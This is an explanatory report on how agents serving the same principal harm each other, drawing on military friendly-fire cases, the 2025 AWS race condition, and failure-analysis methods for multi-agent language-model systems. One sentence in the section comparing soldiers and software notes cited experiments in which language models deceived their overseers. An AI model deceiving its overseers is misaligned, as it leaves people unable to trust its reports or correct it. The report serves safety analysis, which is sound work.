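# Preventing autonomous systems on the same side from harming each other

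## What same-side harm is and how it happens

Same-side harm is damage or lost work that one agent causes to another serving the same principal, without either intending it. An agent is a software or robotic system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction. The principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for, such as an air force, a company or a programmer. Armies faced this problem long before such systems existed, and they call their version fratricide, or friendly fire, which means attacking one's own or allied forces by mistake.

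On 2 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an American F-4G aircraft fired a missile designed to home in on enemy radars. The missile failed to acquire its target, locked on to an American radar without a human choosing it, and wounded two soldiers, according to *Who Goes There* (1993), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Same-side harm also occurs in software. In October 2025, two copies of the same maintenance program at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, were updating the same set of address records. Between them, they deleted the address of a database service on which many other AWS services depended.

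Large groups of agents tend to follow one of two designs. In a swarm, robots or drones coordinate mainly through local rules instead of individual commands. In the other design, a component called an orchestrator divides a task, assigns the parts to agents and combines the results. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) defines such a system for language models, in which a supervisor splits the task, each sub-agent works from its own local information, and the supervisor merges the outputs, for instance by a vote. The paper calls the supervisor "the principal", but this report keeps that word for the person or organisation that owns the system, because an orchestrator is software and can be wrong about what its owner wants.

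### Four mechanisms

The simplest mechanism is mistaken identity, in which one system takes another for an enemy, an intruder or a broken part. In May 1941, British torpedo planes hunting the German battleship Bismarck attacked the British cruiser Sheffield. The two ships looked nothing alike, but the crews were expecting the Bismarck. The torpedoes missed. Computers make the same kind of error. During AWS's October 2025 outage, according to its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, an automatic health checker tested new servers before their network settings had reached them. Some healthy servers failed the test, and the checker took them out of service.

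Failed separation happens when two systems end up in the same place, and it can happen without any confusion about identity. A wartime photograph in the Office of Technology Assessment study shows bombs from an American bomber over Berlin clipping the tail of another that had strayed beneath it. Everyone involved knew both aircraft were American. KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds* reports that in December 2025 two driverless Waymo taxis touched at low speed while turning on a dead-end street in San Francisco, and a third could not get past them.

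Agents can also harm each other by making conflicting changes to shared state, which means the files, records, settings or machines that more than one agent can read and change. The AWS failure is an example. One program, the Planner, regularly wrote new plans for the service's entries in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of addresses. Three identical, independent programs called Enactors put the plans into effect. Before starting, each Enactor checked once that its plan was newer than the one in force.

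1. One Enactor passed this check, then ran into unusual delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The second Enactor began its routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
4. The first Enactor, relying on a check that was by now out of date, overwrote the new plan with its old one.
5. The clean-up deleted that old plan, which was now the live one, and every address for the service disappeared.

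Each program followed its own rules throughout. The fault was a race condition, a timing error in which the result depends on the order in which agents happen to act.

The last of the four, exhausted shared capacity, appeared a few hours later in the same outage. Once the database was back, the system that manages AWS's physical servers tried to renew its claims on all of them at once. The renewals took so long that they timed out before finishing, and the retries lengthened the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". Engineers had to throttle incoming work and restart machines. The shared resource can also be people. Driverless cars generally stop and request remote assistance when their software is uncertain, and during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025 too many Waymos requested it at once. The safety expert Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational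 management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

Real incidents combine these mechanisms, as when AWS went through three of them in one night. The Office of Technology Assessment found that military fratricide, too, is usually the last in a chain of mistakes. The US Army attributed 45 per cent of 58 direct-fire incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam to poor coordination, 26 per cent to misidentified targets and 19 per cent to inexperience. The rest had no known cause. A study of 83 mock battles at an Army training centre found a similar pattern. Knowing where a neighbouring unit was would have been enough to prevent half of the 18 friendly kills, and knowing the position of a single stray vehicle would have prevented another third. In the remaining sixth, friend and enemy were close together, and the shooter would have needed an identification device.

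So percentages of this kind are a poor guide to how much any one remedy would achieve. *Avoiding Fratricide*, a chapter of the same congressional study, cites a computer simulation of land combat in which either perfect knowledge of everyone's position or perfect identification was enough alone to eliminate friendly fire. Two remedies could each prevent 75 per cent of incidents, because many of the incidents they prevent could be the same ones.

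### The record of friendly fire

The best-known statistic comes from the 1991 Gulf War. Friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat, or 24 per cent, and wounded 72 of the 467 who survived their injuries. The figures rest on a Pentagon list of incidents published that August. (A later table in the same study has 146 deaths, which barely changes the share.)

The number of same-side deaths depends on the definition. The Army's training command counts only deliberate fire at people or equipment that the shooter believes to be hostile. The Pentagon list is looser and includes seven Marines killed when an air-launched missile malfunctioned in flight, and a soldier killed by an artillery round that burst too early. Removing those eight leaves 27 deaths, about 18 per cent of the total.

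The 24 per cent figure shocked people because military writers had long used 2 per cent as a rule of thumb. The Office of Technology Assessment reviewed the few occasions on which doctors had recorded the cause of every wound, and found a rate above 2 per cent each time.

| Survey | Deaths from friendly fire | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New Georgia and Burma, 1943–44 | 16% (13% by the Army's narrow definition) | About 100 deaths, recorded by one battalion's doctor |
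| Bougainville, 1944 | 16% (15%) | One beachhead in the Pacific |
| Bougainville autopsies, 1944 | 30% (24%) | 99 bodies, a quarter of the campaign's dead |
| Vietnam, 1967–69 | At least 10% | Counts only four weapon types that were almost certainly in American or allied hands |

The old 2 per cent figure was almost certainly too low. Casualty forms had no entry for fratricide, and in Vietnam clerks filed such deaths under headings like "misadventure". Officers also had reasons to keep quiet. In November 1758, a detachment under George Washington and another British detachment fired on each other in fog, killing between 13 and 40 men. Washington left the circumstances out of the next day's reports and wrote nothing about them for almost thirty years.

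The study's own suggestion that 15 to 20 per cent may be normal also calls for caution, because it extrapolates from a few places, mostly jungle, where good records were kept. Estimates for a single operation can differ by a factor of three. A Canadian wartime study cited in The Dupuy Institute's *A Friendly Fire Discussion* (2025) put friendly artillery's share of Allied casualties in Operation Veritable, a 1945 offensive, at between 7 and 21 per cent. The share looks much lower in later wars. The military news site StrategyPage (2010), a weaker source than the medical surveys, gives 30 US Army friendly-fire deaths in 55 incidents between September 2001 and 2010, about 1 per cent of combat deaths.

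Part of the swing is arithmetic, because friendly fire's share of all deaths rises when the enemy kills few people, and in 1991 the enemy killed very few. Detection also improved. Only American tanks fired depleted-uranium shells, which leave a trace on whatever they hit, so investigators could prove cases that would have gone unproven in an earlier war. *Avoiding Fratricide* concludes that by any absolute measure the problem was no worse in 1991 than before. So the record supports the fairly modest claim that friendly fire is a persistent and under-reported cause of loss, and that nobody has a reliable general rate for it.

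Friendly fire still happens. On 2 March 2026, early in the American war with Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from the US command for the Middle East, confirms that Kuwaiti air defences shot them down by mistake during Iranian air, missile and drone attacks. All six crew members survived, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident. According to TWZ (2026), a defence news site, three unnamed people told the Wall Street Journal that a single Kuwaiti fighter had launched three missiles. TWZ found this plausible from the damage but could not confirm it, and Air Data News noted that neither government had publicly named the weapon. Strictly speaking, this was fratricide between allies, with two principals rather than one.

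The loss of a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 fits the definition exactly. CENTCOM's preliminary assessment, quoted by Pitas and Lang (2026), in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*, attributes the pilot's ejection to "incorrect targeting by another US aircraft". The pilot is in good condition and a full investigation continues. The remaining details are unofficial:

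- People familiar with the incident told Gordon (2026), in *US Fighter Accidentally Shot Down F-16 Near Iran, Pentagon Says*, that the shooter was believed to be another F-16, and that both jets were defending ships and US forces from Iranian missiles and drones.
- An anonymous US official told Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, that American forces had fired on the jet.
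- It was still unclear whether anything had hit the aircraft directly, according to Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*.

The first explanations conflicted. Pentagon officials initially suspected an Iranian missile, according to a Washington Post report cited in The New Voice of Ukraine's *CENTCOM confirms American F-16 that crashed near Strait of Hormuz was downed* (2026). Iran's armed forces blamed another American F-16, while an Iranian news agency credited Iran's air defences. Anyone compiling statistics from first reports might well have recorded this loss as enemy action.

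The Pentagon has since announced that it will replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting", as Toropin reported. The new term fits cases of mistaken identity, but not cases where a bomber is hit by bombs dropped from another bomber flying above it.

No one can yet work out a friendly-fire rate for this war. *US F-16 crashes near Iran* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service counted 81 American aircraft destroyed or damaged by 5 October, but that total combines aircraft that were written off with ones that can be repaired, and it includes many drones as well as crewed aircraft.

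People flew the four lost fighters, and a person very probably controlled whatever shot them down. The losses are therefore evidence about crowded, fast-moving battles, not about autonomous weapons. Closer precedents for automation include the Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 and the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which shot down a US Navy jet in December 2024.

### How far the comparison reaches

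Software agents, like soldiers, can harm their own side out of ignorance. On Guam in August 1944, two battalions of the same American division fired mortar rounds to calibrate their weapons for the night. Some rounds landed near the other battalion. Each battalion mistook them for Japanese fire and shot back, eventually with tanks. They discovered the mistake partly because each asked the same artillery battalion to shell the other. Their interests didn't conflict, but they had no shared information about who was where until both requests reached a resource they shared.

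Rauba and colleagues show why AI agents are open to the same trouble. Each agent works within a limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at a time, so what a sub-agent has read stays private unless it passes the information on. Its reasoning may also stay hidden. Rauba and colleagues treat this gap as harmless so long as the agents report truthfully and their incentives align with the supervisor's, but the AWS case counts against that. The Enactors were ordinary automation with no goals of their own, and they still took down the service because one of them was acting on stale information. The discussion here assumes that agents of one principal share its goal. The paper disputes that assumption for language models, citing experiments in which models deceived their overseers.

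One weakness in the comparison is that software agents seldom face an enemy at the moment of error, though an agent defending a network against an intruder does. A pilot who waits for certainty may be killed, and the Office of Technology Assessment warned that overly strict rules against friendly fire could lose more lives to enemy action than they save. A program about to edit a file can usually ask first with only a short delay, so its owner can set stricter rules than an air force would accept.

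Software mistakes can also sometimes be undone, whereas the first shot from a modern weapon is often fatal. AWS restored its deleted records in under three hours, but the backlog and the faulty health checks disrupted parts of the cloud until the following afternoon, more than fourteen hours after the first failure. Some actions, such as a payment or an email to a customer, have no undo command.

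Copying can also lead to same-side harm. A company can run a thousand instances of one agent, all with the same blind spot and all working far faster than a person can follow. Soldiers vary more, although military procedure can make them behave like copies. On 24 July 1944, near St Lô in Normandy, a faulty bomb rack on a lead aircraft released its load early. The other 15 bombers in the group had orders to drop when the leader dropped, and they did. The bombs killed 25 American soldiers and wounded 131.

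Identical software is at least easier to correct than a bomber group, because a repair to one copy can go to all the others. Once AWS understood the race condition, it switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until engineers could fix them.

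## Listing the ways the systems can interfere

Testing one of AWS's Enactors on its own would have revealed nothing wrong, because the fault lay in how two of them could interfere with each other's work. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) likewise start from the premise that putting safe agents together does not guarantee a safe group, in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a guide for organisations that control all their own agents. So the first task is to find out where the systems can interact, before anyone fits an identification device or writes a traffic rule.

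### The interaction table

The simplest tool is a table with a row for each agent and a column for each thing that more than one agent might need: places, radio frequencies, data, tools and quotas. Each cell records whether the agent reads that thing (R), changes it (C) or uses some of it up (U).

A hypothetical farm has two drones and three software agents. The scheduling agent writes the day's flight plan. The maintenance agent updates the drones' software and removes faulty drones from the plan. The purchasing agent orders supplies.

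| | Airspace over the fields | Radio channel | Flight plan | Charging pad | Language-model quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey drone | U | U | R | U | – |
| Spraying drone | U | U | R | U | – |
| Scheduling agent | – | – | R, C | – | U |
| Maintenance agent | – | U | R, C | – | U |
| Purchasing agent | – | – | – | – | U |

The analyst reads down each column and lists every pair of agents in which one changes something that the other reads or changes. Two agents that only read the same thing can't harm each other through it. The flight plan puts five pairs on the list: the two software agents that edit it, and each drone with each of those editors. The airspace adds a sixth, the two drones. Where several agents use up the same resource, the analyst adds up their demand at the busiest moment. For the language-model quota, that total covers the whole group. The purchasing agent shares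 only this quota with the others, so its four pairs, out of ten possible, are left off the list.

That filtering matters because the number of pairs grows quickly as agents are added. Each of *n* agents can meet *n* − 1 others, which counts every pair twice, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Five agents make 10 pairs and 20 agents make 190. *CoAgent* (2026), a paper on coordinating agents that share data, mentions a commercial product, Kimi Agent Swarm, that puts up to a hundred agents on one job. A hundred agents make 4,950 pairs, too many to examine by hand. But if 20 agents work in five groups of four, and no group uses another group's resources, filtering leaves only 30 of the 190 pairs.

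Checking the systems in pairs is also only a minimum. The AWS failure required three, a Planner and two Enactors, so a column with several Cs is worth examining as a whole. Each running copy of an agent needs its own row, because the two Enactors were the same program and a single "Enactor" row would have hidden the conflict between them.

Filling in the cells is harder than it looks. According to *CoAgent*, agents read and change things such as files, web pages and the settings of server clusters. *S-Bus* (2026) reports that three existing frameworks for building agent teams, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, have no rules about which agent owns a piece of shared text and may write to it, so the team has to decide that itself. The *S-Bus* software sits between the agents and their shared text and reconstructs what each has read, but its guarantees cover only the reads it can observe.

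The table can also be wrong in a more ordinary way, when it records what the rules say and people do something else.

### The 1994 Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. This account relies mainly on *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), in which GAO, the auditing arm of the US Congress, reviewed the official investigation. Operation Provide Comfort protected Iraq's Kurds, partly by keeping Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone north of the 36th parallel. The crew of an AWACS, a radar plane, controlled the coalition's flights and was supposed to identify any unknown aircraft.

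Each day, fighters searched the zone before other aircraft went in. The Army helicopters had an official exemption because they flew so often to Zakhu, a town near the zone's edge. But nobody had told the fighter pilots about the exemption, according to Leveson, Allen and Storey in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident*.

That morning the helicopters checked in with the AWACS, landed at Zakhu, then reported leaving for Irbil, much deeper in the zone. Mountains hid them from radar, and the AWACS crew dropped the helicopter symbol from their screens. The F-15s entered the zone about an hour after the helicopters. The lead pilot soon detected a low, slow contact and checked it with his identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft reply to automatically. He got no valid reply in one mode. When he tried another mode, which was encrypted,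 the friendly symbol appeared for about a second and then disappeared.

He reported the contact to the AWACS twice. Nobody there told him about the helicopters, although the AWACS was receiving friendly IFF signals from them. He then flew past and looked at them for three or four seconds. The Black Hawks were carrying extra fuel tanks on stub wings, and he mistook them for Hinds, Russian-built helicopters that Iraq flew with weapons on their stub wings. He asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "Tally two", meaning only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot fired one missile.

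An Air Force official told GAO that more than 130 mistakes contributed to the shootdown. Many involved things the two pairs of aircraft needed to have in common.

| What they needed in common | Black Hawks | F-15s |
|---|---|---|
| IFF code (Mode I) | 42, for flights outside the zone | 52, for flights inside it |
| Radio frequency | En-route frequency | No-fly-zone frequency |
| Type of radio | Ordinary | Anti-jamming, which the helicopters could not receive |
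| Controller on the AWACS | En-route controller | No-fly-zone controller |
| Rule for entering the zone | No need to wait for the fighters' search | No friendly aircraft inside before the search |
| Helicopter flight times | Known to their own crews | Missing from the pilots' briefing |

The wrong IFF code is the best-known item, but matching codes might have changed nothing. The head of the official investigation concluded that the wrong code had prevented a reply. GAO sided with a later Air Force analysis, which found that at the settings the lead pilot described for some of his attempts, his equipment should have displayed any reply in that mode, whatever the code. GAO could not explain the missing reply in either that mode or the encrypted mode.

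Even on the same frequency, the F-15 pilots would have had to turn off the anti-jamming feature to talk to the Black Hawks. Their orders told them to do this for several types of aircraft, but the Black Hawk was not one of them.

These mismatches arose because an Army centre controlled the helicopters and an Air Force headquarters controlled the fighters. The two chains of control met only at the commander of the whole task force, and a reorganisation in 1991 had abolished the post responsible for communication between them. Stars and Stripes (1994) reported that the official investigation found no single agency was responsible for coordinating the movements of both groups of aircraft.

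The task force commander assumed that every squadron received the helicopters' schedule, because he sometimes flew F-16s and the F-16 pilots' briefings included it. Leveson and colleagues explain that the head of that F-16 squadron had made a special effort to get the schedule because his pilots sometimes flew low. The F-15 squadron never flew low and had not asked for it.

One remaining safeguard was an officer aboard the AWACS who had authority to stop an attack. The pilots' orders required them to report any unidentified aircraft to him, but they didn't. He knew about the interception, but he told investigators he had no idea they would act so quickly. About a week earlier, another officer in that post had ordered F-15s to break off from an Iraqi aircraft, and their pilots had at first ignored him.

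Within days, commanders put helicopter flight times into the daily orders, gave the Black Hawks radios that could reach the fighters, and required a spoken check of every aircraft's encrypted IFF before it entered the zone. They also had white stripes painted on the rotor blades. Most of these changes fix a problem listed in the table above.

### Drift and control

In his book *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, a US Army officer who studied organisations, gave the best-known explanation of why so many trained people had stopped following the written procedures. He called it practical drift, in which people's actions slowly move away from what the rules require.

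In Snook's account, planners write rules for the rare day when every unit depends closely on every other. On ordinary days the units hardly affect each other, so some of the rules seem like wasted effort, and each unit settles into habits that suit its own work. Nothing goes wrong, so the habits look safe, but each unit still assumes that the others follow the original rules. When the rare day comes, every unit acts sensibly by its own standards, but their habits conflict.

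The AWACS crews had drifted from procedure in how they handled helicopters. The en-route controller was supposed to hand each aircraft over to the no-fly-zone controller at the boundary, but helicopters usually stayed near the edge and soon came back, so the crews had stopped handing them over. The Black Hawk pilots had drifted too. Other pilots from their unit told GAO that they routinely kept using the code for outside the zone after entering it, and that nobody had ever corrected them.

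Leveson and colleagues agree with Snook about the drift but dispute one detail. He attributed the missed handover to a broken computer terminal, which had put the two controllers in separate seats. They reply that controllers normally skipped the handover even when sitting side by side. This matters for prevention because repairing a terminal is much easier than changing a habit that a whole organisation has accepted.

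Their own analysis uses STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a model of accidents from the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson. When she proposed it, Leveson argued that a useful accident model should go beyond assigning blame. STAMP treats an accident as a failure to enforce a safety constraint, such as "no one fires at a friendly aircraft". The analyst draws the hierarchy of controllers responsible for that constraint, here running from the pilots up to the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For each controller, the analyst examines what it could order, what information it relied on, what feedback kept that information up to date, and who else was controlling the same thing.

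The F-15 pilots had wrong information (that there were no friendly helicopters in the zone), and their feedback was a glimpse at high speed. Aboard the AWACS, the surveillance crew and the other controllers each told investigators that the other group was responsible for tracking and identifying unknown aircraft in the zone. It was also unclear who should control helicopters near the boundary. Leveson and colleagues also describe "asynchronous evolution", in which one part of a system changes and the parts that depend on it do not, as when the Air Force bought new radios but the Army didn't. Software teams often do this, for example when they give one agent a new tool without updating the other agents' instructions.

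STAMP's weakness is that it lists many flaws without ranking them. GAO would not predict whether even a call to the officer on the AWACS would have changed the outcome, and a control diagram can't show that either.

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the companion method for use before an accident. The analyst names the losses to avoid, draws the control structure, and then checks each command for four ways it could be unsafe. On the invented farm, the loss is a crashed drone, and the command to examine is the maintenance agent's "install update", which restarts a drone's flight software.

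- **Missing when needed.** A drone with a known software fault gets no update, and the scheduling agent launches it.
- **Given when it is unsafe.** The update starts while the drone is in the air.
- **Given too early, too late or in the wrong order.** The maintenance agent reads in the flight plan that the survey drone is idle until noon. The scheduling agent then brings the flight forward, and the update starts a minute after take-off.
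- **Stopped too soon or continued too long.** The scheduling agent launches the drone halfway through an update, leaving the software incomplete.

The last step is to look for causes. In the third case, neither agent broke a rule. The maintenance agent relied on an outdated copy of the plan, much as the delayed Enactor relied on an old check, and it had no feedback from the drone. No drone may therefore be in the air during an update, but neither agent can enforce this constraint alone. Either the drones must reject updates while flying, or the farm needs an arbiter, a component with authority to decide which of two conflicting actions goes ahead.

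All of that came from one command by one agent. STPA is too slow for a team with 190 pairs to use on every one, but the interaction table is a quick way to choose where to use it. Here it would point to the flight plan, the only thing two agents change.

### What recorded failures add

A team can also start from failures that other people have recorded. For language-model agents, the standard collection is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Mert Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. They gathered traces, the logs of what agents wrote and did, and counted a run as a failure if the system did not achieve its task. They derived their 14 types of failure from the traces instead of from an existing theory. Three annotators independently labelled 15 traces and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect). A language model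 then labelled a larger set of traces.

*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares from an early version of the study, which covered more than 200 traces from seven agent frameworks.

| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specification issues | 42% | Disobeying the task description, repeating steps, losing the conversation history |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 37% | Ignoring another agent's input, failing to ask for clarification |
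| Task verification | 21% | Inadequate checking of the output |

These figures are shares of the failures, not failure rates. *Position* (2026), a paper urging designers to prioritise the control of simultaneous actions, puts the failure rates at between 41 and 86.7 per cent, depending on the system and benchmark.

MAST is best read as a baseline from early 2025. Its public data has since grown to 1,642 traces, but the models in it include GPT-4o and CodeLlama, which are far behind the models that companies now run as agents. Its percentages will therefore probably go out of date sooner than its categories.

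Later researchers have also found that the middle category, inter-agent misalignment, is less uniform than its name suggests. In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) searched traces with this label for cases in which one agent misjudged what another knew or needed. Of 423 traces in the first pool, 258 paired a problem-solving agent with a program that only ran its code, so there was no second agent to misjudge. They then reviewed 242 traces from other systems and found 39 clear cases. In one, a supervising agent worked with account passwords when the agent operating Spotify needed an access token. They used strict criteria because they wanted cases they could turn into test questions, so 39 is a lower limit. The share of traces that qualified also varied with the model. In one framework, 28 of 53 traces qualified with GPT-4o and only 4 of 47 with Claude.

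Other types of failure depend on how a system is built. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that three of MAST's 14 failure types, including lost conversation history, occur only when agents share a process, not when each keeps its own context. The paper adds other types, such as an agent never discovering that another agent has the capability it needs. Some of these arise only between agents working for different principals, so they are less directly relevant to same-side harm.

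### Why timing faults are missing

None of MAST's three categories is about timing, and researchers disagree about whether the data includes timing faults under another category. *Position* reinterprets the 37 per cent for inter-agent misalignment as stale reads and inconsistent state. A stale read occurs when an agent acts on a copy of something that another agent has since changed, as the maintenance agent did on the farm. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) argues that such failures are largely absent from taxonomies like MAST because current benchmarks do not make agents compete for shared state.

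The second view fits the evidence better. In most of the traces in Ishfaq and Melo's first pool, an agent and a code-running program took turns, so there was little chance for either to overtake the other. *Position* itself limits its claim to agents that read or change the same data while they work, and says that systems with separate inputs face a lower risk.

Researchers probably also miss some timing faults because of how they collect failures. Race conditions depend on small differences in timing, so the same agents may fail in one run and succeed in the next. In a message log, an agent working from an old file can look like one that ignored another agent. Researchers who check only whether each team finished its own task won't notice when a team destroyed someone else's work.

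Incidents in working deployments look different. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* cites a catalogue of 63, made up of runaway loops, endless retries and exhausted budgets, which belong in the table's quota column. MAST covers some of the loops under repeated steps but has no entry for a budget or quota running out. Research on coordination between agents is also thin. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 27 papers on the failures and measurement of language-model agents and classed only two as mainly about coordination. A fault's absence from a taxonomy is therefore weak evidence that it is rare.

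### Choosing a method

Several newer methods try to help a team anticipate trouble in its own system. Reid and colleagues, writing for the Gradient Institute in Australia, offer the most complete one for agents under a single organisation. They list six ways for such a group to fail:

- One agent's errors spread through the others.
- Messages get lost or misread.
- Agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs.
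- Agents endorse each other's mistakes.
- An agent makes wrong assumptions about what another knows or will do.
- Agents pursue separate goals that add up to a poor result for the organisation.

A team finds the items that match its design and tests for them in stages, starting in simulation and only gradually letting the agents take actions with real consequences. The guide doesn't cover how much damage a failure would do or how to respond to it, because both depend on the organisation. Like MAST, it has no separate entry for timing.

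*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tries to predict, from a team's configuration alone, which MAST failures the team will tend to show. In the paper's case studies, agents forecast the outcomes of prediction markets. A group whose members criticised each other abandoned a correct minority view, and a group that worked in sequence passed weak evidence along until it became a confident forecast. The paper makes a modest claim, based on a few cases, that such prediction is feasible "at the resolution of this experiment".

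The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes AgentAsk, a scheme that sorts handover errors in messages between agents into missing data, references whose meaning drifts, corrupted content, and requests that the receiver can't fulfil. These categories make a convenient checklist wherever one agent reads what another writes. However, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) warns against treating automatic labels as definitive explanations, because one failure can have several interacting causes.

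The AWS race condition is a useful test of all of these. No entry in MAST or the Gradient Institute's list would lead an engineer to it. An interaction table would have shown that two Enactors change the same address records, but not how that could go wrong. STPA's third question would have revealed the problem if someone had thought to ask what happens when an Enactor's change arrives very late.

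The failure lists are better at catching problems of judgement. Two agents can repeat the same mistake because they run on the same model, even if they share no file, frequency or quota. An interaction table that covers only physical and digital resources would show them as independent. A team can fix that by adding a column for the model behind each agent.

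## Telling a friend from a threat

An interaction table can show that a missile battery and an aircraft will meet, but the battery's crew still has to tell whether the aircraft is friendly. The main military tool for this is identification friend or foe (IFF), the radio check from which the F-15 pilots got no steady response over Iraq in 1994.

### A coded question and answer

The first IFF sets, in the Second World War, broadcast an identifying number when a radar beam hit the aircraft. A fixed number is easy to record and repeat, so modern sets use a fresh question each time. *Protocols*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, explains the method, which in outline goes like this:

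1. A ground battery, ship or fighter transmits a challenge containing a number it has not used before.
2. The transponder, a radio on the other aircraft that replies automatically, checks that the challenge is genuine.
3. The transponder encrypts the number with a secret key that both sides hold, and sends back the result.
4. The questioner's equipment checks the result with its own copy of the key. If it is correct, a friendly symbol appears on the screen.

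The NATO system in Anderson's account typically sends 250 challenges a second, each different. The timing of the reply also matters. Radio waves cover about 186 miles in a millisecond, so a reply from an aircraft 50 miles away arrives a little over half a millisecond after the challenge, plus the transponder's processing time. A reply that arrives too late for the aircraft's distance on the radar may have come from somewhere else.

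An enemy could otherwise pass the challenge on to a real friendly aircraft and send back that aircraft's answer. A South African officer told Anderson that Cuban MiGs had done this in the late 1980s to bomb a camp in Namibia. A former officer in South Africa's communications security agency disputes the story, saying the country's IFF did not yet use encryption.

A valid reply proves only that a device holding the key is within a certain distance. If the encrypted reply also contains the aircraft's name, and every copy of the key is in trustworthy equipment, the questioner can conclude that this particular aircraft is in range.

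A missing IFF reply proves much less than a reply does. DSCA, the US agency that manages arms sales to allies, describes IFF as showing whether a craft is "friendly or unknown", so a craft that does not reply is not necessarily hostile. A friendly transponder may be broken, loaded with the wrong code or hidden behind a mountain. The crew may also have switched it off, since every reply reveals the aircraft's position. In January 1944 the Allies learned from decrypted messages that German forces were triggering Allied bombers' IFF to track them at twice the normal radar range.

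Procedural identification needs no radio. Commanders tell their gunners that anything on a certain route, at a certain height, during certain hours is friendly. This protects an aircraft with a dead transponder, but an enemy can learn the route, and a damaged aircraft may be unable to follow it. Everyone who might shoot also has to know the procedure, and in 1994 the F-15 pilots never received the Black Hawks' flight times. Transponders and procedures fail for different reasons, so an air force gains from using both.

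### From Mode 4 to Mode 5

For decades, NATO's secure form of identification friend or foe (IFF) was Mode 4, a 1950s design. Aviation Today (2019) reported that Mode 4's code changed once a day. The code in its successor, Mode 5, changes every few seconds, according to the trade magazine Armada International. US and NATO authorities required Mode 5 by 30 June 2020 (Aviation Today, 2019).

Mode 5 also adds a "lethal interrogation", which the shooter's equipment sends just before firing. A friendly transponder should answer it even if the crew has put the transponder on standby. Mode 5 also adds a random delay before each reply so that replies from closely spaced aircraft don't overlap.

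The new mode took a long time to work across the forces. In 2006 the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, warned in *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5* that the Army, Navy and Air Force had separate programmes and vendors, so their equipment might not work together. DOT&E reported that tests up to 2009 still produced false targets and swapped tracks. At a large joint exercise in June 2013, many aircraft and radars did work together. But DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF* records that the Navy's Aegis air-defence system could not join at first, because the published instructions for starting its Mode 5 equipment were wrong. Some command systems could not pass a Mode 5 identification over the forces' shared data link, because they used different versions of the message standard.

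The same exercise found that neither Aegis nor the Army's Patriot missile system could make full use of the lethal interrogation. For Patriot this was a serious gap, because its batteries had killed friendly airmen ten years earlier. (IFF faults also played a part in the USS Gettysburg shootdown.)

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, but they had no general role against aircraft. They nevertheless shot down two friendly jets, killing three people. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile site.

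On 22 March, two days into the invasion, a Patriot's software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The Patriot's crew fired in self-defence and killed the Tornado's two airmen. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* summarises the British inquiry. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through another battery, and they lacked a wider picture of what was flying nearby. IFF also failed, either because the Tornado's transponder didn't work or because the battery couldn't receive its signal.

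Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch, so they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, where they could not fire until someone made them ready. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes how this safeguard failed. Radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and the officer directing the battalion's batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted them prepared, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

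A 2019 report from the Center for Naval Analyses, which Brookings cites, gives a different account of that last step, in which an operator approved the computer's recommendation to fire without checking it independently. The accounts differ on whether a person approved the shot, which matters to anyone who plans to rely on human approval as a safeguard.

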